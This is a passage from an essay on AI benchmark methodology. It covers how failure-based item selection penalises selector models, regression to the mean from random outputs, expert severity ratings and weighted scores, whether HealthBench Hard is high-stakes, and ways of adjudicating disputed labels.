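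Phang and colleagues found similar but weaker signs that selection disadvantages the selecting model in datasets that people wrote against a live model. Writers for the second and third rounds of ANLI worked against RoBERTa, which scored well below chance, while most other models scored around chance. Nie and colleagues had tried to avoid this by randomly choosing among several copies of RoBERTa, trained with different random seeds, for each attempt. These copies still scored only about 20% on the resulting tests. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses of the whole class of models. The other models' scores suggest that some of the weaknesses were specific to RoBERTa, and retraining it with a new seed did not remove them.

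### Evidence from newer models

The models in that study had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers trained them separately for each task. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with today's general-purpose models, but there is some relevant evidence.

Researchers can make items that are hard for one modern model in particular. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, reworded MMLU questions without changing their meaning. They found changes that lowered one model's score while mostly sparing others, enough to alter rankings. They searched for such items deliberately, so their results show that a selector can have weaknesses that other models largely don't share, but not how many of those weaknesses an ordinary filter picks up.

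*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, used models from five families to filter its conversations and later checked whether this had biased the scores. Its builders compared 15 models from those families with three from other families, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. Two of the five families scored notably higher, which the builders attribute to strong safety training. The comparison therefore showed no obvious penalty for the families used for filtering. But a very safe model could lose several points to selection and still outscore the three other models, and three models are a small control group. The comparison by Phang and colleagues was more informative because they knew each model's rank before filtering.

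Selecting items doesn't have to disturb a ranking of models. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) chose items by Fisher information, a measure of how much an item reveals about a model's ability. A ranking based on 1,000 of these items agreed with an outside reference ranking better than one based on all the items did, with a Kendall's τ of up to 0.90. *Benchmark^2* (2026) chose items for their quality, including whether larger models in a family did better on them. Most models kept similar ranks, as did three models that hadn't been used in the selection.

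Past failures can even help keep a small set representative. In *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing*, Ayyad, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to check whether an update had made a coding agent worse by running only some of the tasks. They grouped tasks by whether earlier versions had passed, failed or done both, and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. This cut the typical error in estimating the full score by 31–51% compared with random sampling. A failure filter uses the same records but discards the passes, so it loses the mix of easy and hard tasks.

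### Whose errors define the set

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* shows what happens when a builder keeps every item that any of several models gets wrong. Each of its 2,092 items pairs a correct answer with a flawed one, and a grader has to pick the better answer. The flaws are split equally among four kinds: fabricated facts, reversed logic, overclaims and missing qualifications.

Fabricated facts were the flaw in 62% of the 245 items in its hard subset, up from 25% in the pool, while the share with reversed logic fell to 6.5%. The weaker graders largely caused this shift. GPT-4o-mini was right on only 12.5% of the fabricated-fact items in the subset, compared with 92.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of these fabricated-fact items would have been in the subset even if GPT-4o-mini had been the only selector.

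An item enters the set if any selector answers it incorrectly. If the builder scores the same answers again, a selector that made e errors on the pool therefore scores 1 − e/n on a set of n items. The selectors stay in the same order as on the full pool, but each one's score also depends on which other selectors were used. Adding an error-prone selector enlarges the set with items that the others answered correctly, which raises the others' scores.

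A model that was not a selector gets an advantage, because the errors that it alone makes are missing from the set. Suppose two graders each make 100 errors on the 2,092 items. The one that helped to select the 245 items scores 1 − 100/245, or 59%. If the newcomer made only 70 of its errors on those items, it scores 1 − 70/245, or 71%. (In pooling, by contrast, unjudged documents hurt the newcomer.)

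The set's builders recognised that selecting items with the same graders they would evaluate was circular, so they made another hard subset without using the graders' errors. They sampled about 288 items from the pool and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to make the two answers harder to tell apart by adding a small flaw to the good answer and some correct statements to the bad one. This worked for 139 items.

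Comparing the two subsets helped show which findings to trust. On the subset chosen by errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 11.3 points better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 at noticing missing qualifications, although Sonnet was better overall. This gap disappeared on the constructed subset, where Sonnet scored 36.7% and Haiku 33.3%. The broader finding that the graders with the best overall accuracy were not the best at noticing missing qualifications also appeared on the constructed subset. On that subset, Llama-3.3-70B (56.7%) and GPT-4o-mini (51.7%) noticed the most missing qualifications, though both were among the bottom three overall.

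However, *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* has only 30 constructed items with a missing qualification, and random guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o-mini's result is therefore not evidence that it detects omissions. It may only have been less biased than the others toward the extra statements in the bad answers. The subset is also not fully independent of the graders, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the seven.

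### Failures that happen by chance

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the model can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. A filter based on a single run can't separate items the model usually fails from items it failed by bad luck.

Suppose a pool has 900 easy items, each of which the model fails 5% of the time, and 100 hard items, each of which it fails 80% of the time. If the builder keeps every item the model fails in one run, the resulting "hard" set will have about 45 easy items and 80 hard ones, so more than a third of it will be easy.

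If the same model takes the test again, it should fail about 2 of the 45 easy items and 64 of the 80 hard ones, which is 53% of the set. Its score would rise from 0 to 47%, although the model has not changed. If the builder had released a new version in the meantime, the whole rise could have looked like progress.

This is regression to the mean. Items chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one the next time, because luck contributed to the first result and doesn't repeat. The size of the effect is easy to work out. If f is the chance that the model fails an item, a single run selects items in proportion to f, and the expected failure rate on a second run is

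mean of f² / mean of f,

which is 0.06625/0.125, or 53%, in the example. The same result can be written in terms of the model's accuracy a on the full pool:

expected new score = (1 − ρ) · a.

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in single results that comes from lasting differences between items. If the model always gives the same result on the same item, ρ is 1 and the model's score stays at 0. If all the items are equally hard for the model, ρ is 0 and its score returns to a, because the filter has selected only items the model failed by chance. In the example, a is 87.5% and ρ is about 0.46.

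Bartolo and colleagues retrained each of their three selectors on the same data, changing only the random seed and the order of the training examples. The original models had scored 0% on the test questions written against them. The retrained copies gave exactly the right answer to 11.6% of those questions for BiDAF, 18.9% for BERT and 16.1% for RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues treat these figures as a baseline, because a later model has to beat them to count as an improvement.

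### How unstable the answers of current models are

The worked example shows a larger effect than most measurements on short tasks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. On average, a model passed all five times or failed all five times on about 80% of the problems. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. If a model that is 87.5% accurate on the pool were rerun on the items it failed, its score on them would rise from 0 to about 22% at the median correlation and to about 36% at the lowest.

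Those figures come from a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) used a higher temperature and generated ten answers to each of 1,001 law questions with a small model in five configurations. In 11.6% of question-configuration pairs, some answers were right and others wrong. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), which tests whether models can operate particle-physics software, repeated its tasks five times. Of 280 model-task pairs, 49 passed on some runs and failed on others.

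Overall scores can hide this instability. On HEPToolBench, a model's average score typically varied by only about 1.3 points between runs, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. A failure filter prevents this cancelling because it keeps the unlucky results from one run and drops the lucky ones.

Agents, which take many steps to complete a task, can be much less stable. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. One agent solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37%. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not make the runs identical. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small early differences led to different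 solutions. A hard set built from one run of such an agent would include many problems that the agent failed by chance.

### Repeated runs, and what they cannot fix

Running the selector several times before choosing the items helps only if the rule for choosing them is sensible. The table shows the results of applying four rules to the 1,000 items in the worked example.

| The builder keeps an item if the model fails | Easy items kept, out of 900 | Hard items kept, out of 100 | Expected score on a new run |
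|---|---|---|---|
| its only run | 45 | 80 | 47% |
| at least one of four runs | 167 | 100 | 67% |
| both of two runs | 2 | 64 | 23% |
| at least three of five runs | 1 | 94 | 21% |

Keeping every item with at least one failure lets in even more easy items, because each extra run gives the model another chance to fail by bad luck. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses such a filter to choose training problems for a small model. A problem that the model gets right 90% of the time has a 34% chance of failing at least once in four runs. Including easy problems does little harm in training, where the model can still learn from them, but it dilutes a hard test set. Requiring two failures out of two removes nearly all the easy items but also a third of the hard ones. Requiring three failures out of five works best here, but it takes five times as many runs as testing each item once.

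An easier precaution is to score the selector only on new runs, not on the run used to select the items. In the example, the old version of the model would then score 47% instead of an artificial 0, the same as an unchanged new version. Detecting a small gain still takes many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that, on SWE-bench Verified, it takes about nine runs to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement.

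More runs also don't make up for having too few items. Zhou and colleagues calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for a model's performance on new problems of the same kind by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The rest of the uncertainty comes from which problems are in the set. They therefore recommend doing two or three runs to measure the instability, then spending the remaining money on more problems.

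Scoring on new runs cannot remove the selector's disadvantage either, because some of its weaknesses persist across runs. Suppose Model A and Model B both have the failure rates from the example, so each is 87.5% accurate on the pool. Each has 100 hard items, but only 50 are hard for both. A builder selects 125 items with one run of Model A and then scores both models on new runs. Model A still gets 47%, while Model B fails only about 38 of the 125 items and gets 69%. Model B therefore scores more than 20 points higher on the set, even though the two models are equally accurate on the pool.

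### Choosing other selectors

The most direct way to avoid this penalty is to leave the models used to select items out of the comparison. Phang and colleagues recommend against judging a set's difficulty by those models' scores. But other models are usually related to the selector, and excluding the selector alone may not be enough. Phang and colleagues found the penalty between models that shared a pretrained base but were fine-tuned separately, so if one version of a commercial model is excluded, the next version may still be penalized. Builders also prefer to select with the strongest models available, which are the ones readers most want to compare.

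Using several selectors spreads the penalty among them, but the selectors need to be unrelated. The copies of RoBERTa in the ANLI experiment differed only in their random seeds and shared most of their weaknesses. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using groups of selectors in future work, and Phang and colleagues suggest a varied group, although it would cost considerably more to run.

The set also depends on how the selectors' results are combined. If one failure is enough to include an item, most of the set comes from the weakest model's failures, as happened with GPT-4o-mini. If every selector has to fail, the set reflects only their shared weaknesses, and models outside the group may find it easier. Averaging the selectors' pass rates is a compromise. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) runs a panel of models repeatedly on each item and compares 15 filters, some of which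 keep items whose average pass rate falls within a chosen range. If one model always fails an item and the rest always pass, the average is about 89%, so a range of 5% to 95% keeps the item. A range of 40% to 60% left only 30 to 64 items in three of the four areas tested.

Neither repetition nor a varied group of selectors helps with disputed or mislabelled items. Phang and colleagues found that low-agreement items were overrepresented whichever model did the selecting, so they did not expect a mixture of selectors to solve the problem. Repetition can make it worse. A model that reliably answers a mislabelled item correctly is marked wrong on every run, so even the strictest rule in the table will keep that item.

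## What makes an item high-stakes

An item's stakes are the harm that would follow if someone acted on a wrong output. A selector model's failures show only which items are hard for it, so builders need to judge harm separately to find the high-stakes items.

"I have crushing chest pain that spreads to my left arm. Should I call an ambulance?" is an easy, high-stakes question. A current model should answer it correctly, but a person who followed wrong advice could die. Telling a kuvasz from a Great Pyrenees in a photograph is hard, because both are large white dogs, but a mistake rarely matters.

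People also call a test high-stakes when a lot depends on its result, as with a medical licensing exam. In this sense, the stakes come from how someone uses the test, not from its items. If a company chose a supplier by how well its models identified dogs in photographs, a contract might depend on the result even though misidentifying a dog would hurt nobody.

The harm also depends on which wrong output the system gives. If a chatbot recommends ibuprofen to the man on warfarin, he could bleed seriously, whereas if it recommends an overpriced mattress, he only loses money. Raters therefore need to know which error they are rating, or agree to judge each item by the worst answer a system might plausibly give.

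### How experts rate severity

Severity scales usually have a few ordered levels, each with a written description called an anchor. Without anchors, raters may disagree about what "severe" or "moderate" means. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether models repeat harmful advice that a clinician has given them. Other clinicians rated the harm each piece of advice could do as none, mild, moderate, severe or death, and wrote a short reason for each rating. They used World Health Organization definitions, which describe severe harm as needing life-saving or other major treatment and either shortening life or causing major lasting damage.

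Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a larger set around clinical harm. Its 100 cases are based on real requests for advice that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. The team listed actions a doctor might take in each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and the full set has 4,249 of them. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9 without seeing one another's ratings.

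A rating of 7, 8 or 9 means the doctor should take the action, and omitting it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm respectively. A rating of 3, 2 or 1 means the doctor should not take the action, and taking it could cause mild, moderate or severe harm respectively. Ratings from 4 to 6 are uncertain and have no harm level. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors that AI systems made. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases.

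For 95.5% of the actions rated appropriate or inappropriate, the three physicians' ratings were at most two points apart, so they agreed on what to do, but not necessarily on how severe the harm would be. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that judgements of severe harm are noisy. They count an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it that way, and otherwise lower it by one level. This makes the severe label more trustworthy but probably leaves out some severe errors.

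The physicians rated possible actions instead of the models' answers, so they could not favour a particular system, and the team can reuse the ratings for new models. An automated grader matches each answer to the rated actions, and it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But a dangerous suggestion doesn't lower a model's score if it matches none of the listed actions. To make such gaps less likely, the team collected candidate actions from eight models.

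### Keeping likelihood apart from harm

A severity rating should not include the chance that a system will make the error, because the test measures that. If raters gave the chest pain question a low severity because hardly any model would get it wrong, a model that did get it wrong would lose very few points for advice that could kill someone.

Severity is harder to separate from the chance that a wrong output leads to injury. A single dose of ibuprofen will probably not make the man on warfarin bleed, but it could cause a fatal bleed. A rater who considers the most likely outcome might call the advice mild, while one who considers the worst outcome would call it severe.

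Wu and colleagues asked their physicians whether an action's expected benefits outweighed its expected harm. Expected harm combines probability and severity, so a common, moderate side effect and a rare, fatal one could receive the same rating. Combining them is reasonable for choosing a treatment, since doctors have to weigh both, but a reader can't recover the two parts from the rating. Builders who need them separately can ask raters to assume that the patient follows the advice and to record how severe a given outcome would be and how likely it is.

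### Models as raters

Expert ratings are expensive, so some builders have models judge the stakes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) needed thousands of labelled texts to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The probes were meant to recognise conversations where the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences.

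GPT-4o wrote the training texts and rated the stakes of each from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating. Its instructions described only the two ends of the scale. The team treated scores of 1 to 3 as low-stakes and 8 to 10 as high-stakes, and discarded texts with scores in between or low confidence. They labelled texts from six existing datasets the same way for testing, although the paper gives the confidence cut-off for these as 8 in one place and 6 in another.

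Discarding unclear cases makes the labels more reliable but removes the conversations whose stakes are hardest to judge. The labels can also miss stakes that depend on where a system is deployed. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a routine request for a stock price becomes high-stakes when an agent supplies live trading information.

To check GPT-4o's labels, the researchers rated 20 texts from each test dataset, with two people rating each text. They agreed with GPT-4o on whether a text was high-stakes about 87% of the time, and with each other about 78% of the time. If the raters had shared an idea of stakes that differed from GPT-4o's, they should have agreed with each other more often than with GPT-4o. Two people who each independently depart from GPT-4o's labels 13% of the time would agree about 77% of the time, close to the observed rate. This is good evidence for the labels, but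 the raters were the project's own researchers, and the texts had already passed the filter for clear cases. On a set of adversarial prompts that often required cultural knowledge, the raters agreed with each other only 58% of the time.

Different models may also use the same scale differently. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which has a panel of models score the harm in 2,849 medical answers, cites a study by Nasser in which model judges were consistent with themselves but barely agreed with one another on absolute scores. Their Krippendorff's α was about 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The average of such scores depends on which models are on the panel.

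### Severity-weighted scores

Once every item has a severity level, builders can give worse errors more weight. If item i has weight wᵢ, and eᵢ is 1 when the system gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, a simple weighted score is

1 − Σwᵢeᵢ / Σwᵢ.

Suppose a set has 80 mild items, 15 moderate ones and five severe ones, with weights of 1, 8 and 24.

| | Mild errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors | Unweighted score | Weighted score |
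|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 92% |
| System B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 92% | 81% |

System B makes fewer errors, but System A is ahead once the errors are weighted. The ranking depends on the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, System B would stay slightly ahead, at 89.6% to 88.8%. If mild errors count 1 and moderate ones 8, the ranking flips when the weight of a severe error exceeds 6.5.

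The weights of 1, 8 and 24 come from Wu and colleagues, who use them in a more complicated score that combines precision and recall. They tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes barely affected the ranking of models. This choice makes the ranking less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a severe error is as bad as 24 mild ones. Steep weights tend to pass such a test anyway, because once severe errors dominate the score, giving them more weight changes little.

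Weighting also makes scores less precise. The 100 weighted items in the example give about the same precision as 26 equally weighted ones, using the common approximation (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ². System B's entire deficit comes from two severe errors. Publishing the number of errors at each level lets readers see this and apply their own weights.

### ImageNet-Major and obvious mistakes

A severity scale can also measure something other than harm, as in ImageNet-Major. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that image classifiers sort into 1,000 classes. By 2022, leading models got so few of them wrong that Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues could inspect every mistake one model made by hand (*When does dough become a bagel?*, 2022). The model made 676 apparent mistakes on about 20,000 photographs for which earlier reviewers had recorded multiple acceptable labels.

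Earlier reviewers had never assessed 221 of these predictions. Five reviewers voted independently on each of the 221, discussed every case without a unanimous vote, and took the majority view or marked a tie as unclear. They then graded all the remaining mistakes and overturned some of the earlier reviewers' decisions. In total, they found that 298 of the 676 predictions were correct, were unclear, or had an original label that was wrong or problematic. They rated 155 of the 378 real mistakes, or about 41%, as major.

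The team then ran three more models on those 155 photographs and kept the 68 on which at least three of the four models made a major mistake. They also tried to add every other acceptable label, so that later models would not lose points for correct answers that nobody had reviewed.

Selection lowered the scores of the models used for it, as it usually does. The first model scored 0 out of 68 by design, and the other three got 9, 19 and 24 right. The model that got 24 right was the least accurate of the four on the full set of photographs. A recent model not used for selection got 42 right.

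A mistake in this set is "major" if it would be obvious to a person who understands the classes. Calling dough a jigsaw puzzle is major, though it hurts nobody, while confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees is minor. Mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible lookalike could kill someone, but it would also be minor by this definition because most people wouldn't notice the mistake. An obvious mistake may even do less harm than a subtle one, since people are more likely to catch it.

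Obviousness suits the set's actual purpose, which was to collect items on which a perfect score should be achievable. But the mistakes most obvious to people are not necessarily the easiest for models to fix. Vasudevan and colleagues found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major mistakes first.

### Whether HealthBench Hard is a high-stakes set

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The company Synduct tested its medical assistant, DR. INFO, on a subset called HealthBench Hard. In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) say they chose this subset partly "due to its relevance for high-stakes scenarios".

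*Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, describes HealthBench Hard as 1,000 conversations selected for difficulty, on which leading models scored below 32%. Selection for difficulty doesn't establish that the conversations are high-stakes. Another subset, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations that involve at least one of 34 criteria validated by several physicians. These criteria are more closely related to stakes because they cover critical behaviour, such as referring someone to emergency care, but the conversations were selected for agreement among physicians, not for severity.

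The Hard subset includes high-stakes items. In one example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a patient with haemophilia keeps bleeding and his blood pressure is falling. In another of their examples from the subset, a user demands a final answer on the cause of a headache and refuses to give more information.

HealthBench weights scoring criteria by their importance within a conversation. In the haemophilia case, the answer gained 7 points for mentioning fluids but lost 10 for not telling the user to call for emergency help, leaving it with −3 out of a possible 25. But each conversation's score is a fraction of its own maximum, so the haemophilia and headache cases count equally in the average.

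In its charts for GPT-5, OpenAI reports errors in high-stakes situations using a slice called HealthBench Consensus Urgent, not the Hard subset, which it labels "challenging health conversations". GPT-5's reasoning model scored 46.2% on Hard, but its error rate on the urgent slice was 0.4%.

The two measures ranked the seven OpenAI models in the charts almost identically. The only exception was that o3, an older reasoning model, scored higher on Hard than GPT-5's standard model (31.6% to 25.5%) but made nearly twice as many errors on the urgent slice (3.4% to 1.8%). A Hard score may be a rough guide to which model is safer in urgent cases, at least among models from one developer. It is little help in predicting how often a model will fail in those cases.

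DR. INFO's score of 68% on Hard therefore shows that it does well on difficult conversations, but doesn't establish that it is safe in dangerous ones. Comparing it with other models also needs care, because Synduct took their scores from published results. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that one alternative grader scored the same OpenAI model 27.4 points higher on Hard than OpenAI had.

One way to choose a high-stakes subset of HealthBench is to start from physicians' judgements of urgency. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (2026) used 453 conversations from the emergency-referral theme on which physicians had a clear majority view. The physicians classed 139 as emergencies, 180 as emergencies only under certain conditions, and 134 as non-emergencies. Selecting by theme alone would therefore include many non-urgent conversations, although these are useful for testing whether a model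 sends people to hospital unnecessarily.

### A hard set with low severity scores

Like HealthBench Hard, *LingLanMedBench* (2026), a benchmark for traditional Chinese medicine, selects its hard items without considering harm. It ranks items by how badly 14 models do on them and how much the models' scores vary, and its hard subset takes the top 400 from each of 13 tasks.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and selects for low severity. It plants errors in chains of medical reasoning to test whether models can find the faulty steps. Its hard subset contains 700 of the 6,500 test questions, chosen for having the lowest severity scores among those that met three conditions. Each faulty step has only one type of error, the error leaves the final answer unchanged, and GPT-4o-mini failed the original question in all eight attempts.

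Eight of nine leading models did worse on this subset than on the full test, by 1.5 points on average across all nine. GPT-5.4 fell from 75.4 to 72.8, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed the same. Low-severity errors may be harder to find because they are subtler, but the other three conditions could also explain the drop.

The severity score itself comes from a formula:

0.35 × share of steps affected + 0.35 × importance of the step for safety + 0.30 × weight of the error type.

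The first term measures how widespread an error is, and a widespread error may be easier to notice without being more harmful. Suppose two errors of the same type occur in ten-step chains. One affects a single step of "major" importance (0.7), so its first two terms add up to 0.28. The other affects nine steps, but the targeted step is of "minor" importance (0.1), so its first two terms add up to 0.35. The second error gets the higher severity score, although the first may be more dangerous to a patient. Zheng and colleagues state that their severity levels are not independent ratings of clinical harm by physicians.

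### Whose judgement of harm

The word "severe" or "high-stakes" in a set's description can reflect very different judgements.

| Source | What the ratings or selection measure | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Medical harm from taking or omitting an action | Three physicians per action |
| *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* | Medical harm from a wrong next step | Clinicians using WHO definitions |
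| *No-Harm-Jury* | Harm in a model's medical answer | A panel of models |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Possible consequences of a conversation | GPT-4o |
| Zheng and colleagues | Severity of a planted error | A formula written by the builders |
| Vasudevan and colleagues | How obvious a mistake is to a person | Five researchers |
| HealthBench Hard | Difficulty only | Scores of leading models |

Physicians' ratings are the most direct evidence of clinical harm in the table, but they reflect the views of a particular group. The specialists who rated actions for Wu and colleagues mostly followed the practices of academic hospitals. The team also told them to ignore financial harm, so advice that led a patient to pay for a ruinously expensive but medically harmless treatment would not count as severe.

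Experts can disagree even when the stakes are high. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians judging whether a model's response met a given criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall and in 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. Patients may also weigh harms differently from clinicians. A clinician might rate slight numbness in one finger as mild, but it could end a professional pianist's career.

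## How adjudicators settle the labels

When experts disagree about an item, the builders of an evaluation set need a way to turn the experts' judgements into a reference label. They can count votes, ask the experts to discuss the case, refer it to someone more senior, look for published evidence, or use a statistical model to weight the raters. Each procedure tends to produce a different kind of mistake, and these mistakes are more common on hard items.

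### Majority vote

The simplest procedure is to have several raters judge an item independently and take the majority verdict. If each of three raters is right with probability a, the majority is right with probability

a³ + 3a²(1 − a).

If three raters are each 90% accurate, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. If each is only 60% accurate, as may happen on hard items, the majority is right 64.8% of the time, so the two extra raters add less than five percentage points.

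Unanimous verdicts are also less reliable on hard items. If "error" and "no error" are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous verdict from three raters, each with accuracy a, is right with probability a³/(a³ + (1 − a)³). That is 99.9% for the more accurate raters but only 77% for the 60% accurate raters. If one answer in ten contains an error, three 60% accurate raters who all report one will be right only 27% of the time.

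Majority voting does harm when most raters overlook the problem. In the medical chatbot study by Cecil and Freedman, an individual reader caught about a fifth of the errors. If three such readers worked independently, their majority vote would catch only about 10%, half as many as one reader, because anyone who noticed an error alone would be outvoted. Accepting a report from any of the three would catch about 49% but would also produce more false alarms.

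These figures are for raters who make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that all three follow the same textbook on a random half of the items, so that they give the same answer, right or wrong, and judge the other half independently.

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority right, independent raters | Unanimous verdict right, independent raters | Majority right, half the answers shared | Unanimous verdict right, half the answers shared |
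|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 77.1% | 62.4% | 63.8% |

For the 90% accurate raters, the chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong rises from about one in 700 to one in 17.

### Votes followed by discussion

Raters can also vote first and then discuss the items they disagree on. The five ImageNet reviewers did this with the classifier's predictions. Some of the best evidence on what discussion adds comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that specialists grade from photographs on a five-step scale.

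In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs independently and then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Individually, the specialists had identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of the cases that the consensus put at moderate or worse. Taking the majority of their initial grades raised this to 88.1%, and the remaining 11.9% were identified only through discussion.

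Discussion raised grades more often than it lowered them, which is consistent with graders usually erring by overlooking something small. The majority grade of three general ophthalmologists who also graded the photographs differed from the consensus in 193 cases. A retina specialist who reviewed these cases attributed 36% to missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and 20% to artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like disease. The discussions also exposed gaps in the grading scale. Once the three specialists had agreed on more precise boundaries between grades, many of their initial disagreements disappeared.

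The better labels made progress easier to see. When Krause and colleagues gave their retinopathy model sharper images, its score for detecting mild or worse disease barely rose against the majority vote. Against the consensus, it rose from 0.952 to 0.984. (The score is the area under the curve, the chance that the model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one.)

However, no independent test confirmed that the specialists who changed their minds were right to do so. Discussion can go wrong when a confident or senior participant persuades the others, because the consensus then reflects one person's opinion rather than three independent ones. That probably doesn't explain most of the changes here, because the disagreements had identifiable causes, such as dust. The specialists also said that they had worked more precisely than they usually do in practice, so their consensus is a stricter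 standard than an ordinary clinic applies.

### A senior tie-breaker

Discussion takes up several experts' time at once, so many projects send disagreements to one senior person. In *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy in patients with diabetes*, a study from Egypt, three graders assessed each photograph, and a consultant with at least 14 years of experience settled any disagreement.

One adjudicator's habits can become the standard for every disputed item. A pharmacist who considers single doses of ibuprofen tolerable would clear the answer to the man on warfarin and every similar answer. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian benchmark on professional codes of ethics, using the adjudicator's verdicts instead of the majority vote of the three annotators lowers one rate calculated from the human labels from 18.9% to 13.6%.

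Before comparing scores across benchmarks, readers should check how the builders settled each benchmark's labels. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*, a systematic review of AI for retinopathy screening, includes one study that relied on a single ophthalmologist, one that used two readers and a senior supervisor, and one in which four specialists discussed their disagreements.

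### Checking evidence and ruling on one claim

Builders can ask an adjudicator for authoritative evidence for or against the disputed statement, such as a product leaflet or clinical guideline, instead of an opinion. Anyone can then inspect the source. This works less well when the sources don't address the statement or are out of date, or when a correct judgement depends on details that clinicians know but leaflets omit.

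Adjudicators can also rule on one narrow claim instead of a whole answer. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*, designed such a procedure for mathematics that people can't easily check in full. A critic model that rejects a solution must identify a specific fault, such as a counterexample to a lemma (an intermediate result in a proof). In that case, the adjudicator decides only whether the counterexample refutes the lemma, and upholds the critic's claim, rejects it or leaves it unresolved.

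A panel of models votes first, excluding the two models in the dispute. If the panel is unanimous, its verdict stands. Otherwise, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decides. A second person reviews any ruling the first was unsure about, and a third breaks ties. The human work took about 90 hours for a set of 2,464 candidate question–answer pairs.

An upheld counterexample is strong evidence of an error, but rejecting one objection does not show that the rest of the solution is sound. Marro and colleagues accept that a solution may survive only because the critics were too weak. The procedure also relies on someone being able to demonstrate an error briefly, as with a wrong step in algebra. That may not be possible for a subtly misleading tone in medical advice.

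### Statistical aggregation

A majority vote gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each rater's reliability from the ratings alone.

Their model assumes that each item i has an unobserved true label, and pₖ is the share of items whose true label is k. Each rater j has a table of probabilities, where πʲ(k, l) is the chance that the rater answers l when the true label is k. The table can describe a rater who misses many errors but rarely raises a false alarm. The model also assumes that the raters' answers are independent given the true label.

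The calculation starts from the vote shares on each item and alternates between two steps:

1. **Update the labels.** The probability qᵢₖ that item i has true label k is proportional to pₖ multiplied by πʲ(k, yᵢⱼ) for every rater j who judged the item, where yᵢⱼ is that rater's answer. The probabilities for each item are then scaled to add up to 1.
2. **Update the raters.** The new pₖ is the average of qᵢₖ over all items. The new πʲ(k, l) is the sum of qᵢₖ over the items that rater j labelled l, divided by the sum of qᵢₖ over all the items that rater j judged.

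The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Suppose the final estimates are that 25% of answers contain errors, that one rater catches 90% of errors and the other two catch 40% each, and that all three have a 5% false-alarm rate. On one answer, the first rater reports an error and the other two do not. The weight for "error" is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.081, and the weight for "no error" is 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.034. The estimated chance of an error is therefore 71%, although the majority reported none.

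The method's weak point is its assumption that raters err independently. If two raters learned the same mistaken rule, they will keep agreeing. The method treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy, so it gives both of them more weight and may give less weight to a third rater who is right.

Land and Bikel used a related approach, item response theory, to find faulty answer keys. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for finding faults in image collections, derives its published labels from an item response model and a calibrated threshold.

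### Panels of models

Panels of models are cheap, and builders often hope that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models labelled 1,000 natural language inference items, each also labelled by 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common human label as correct.

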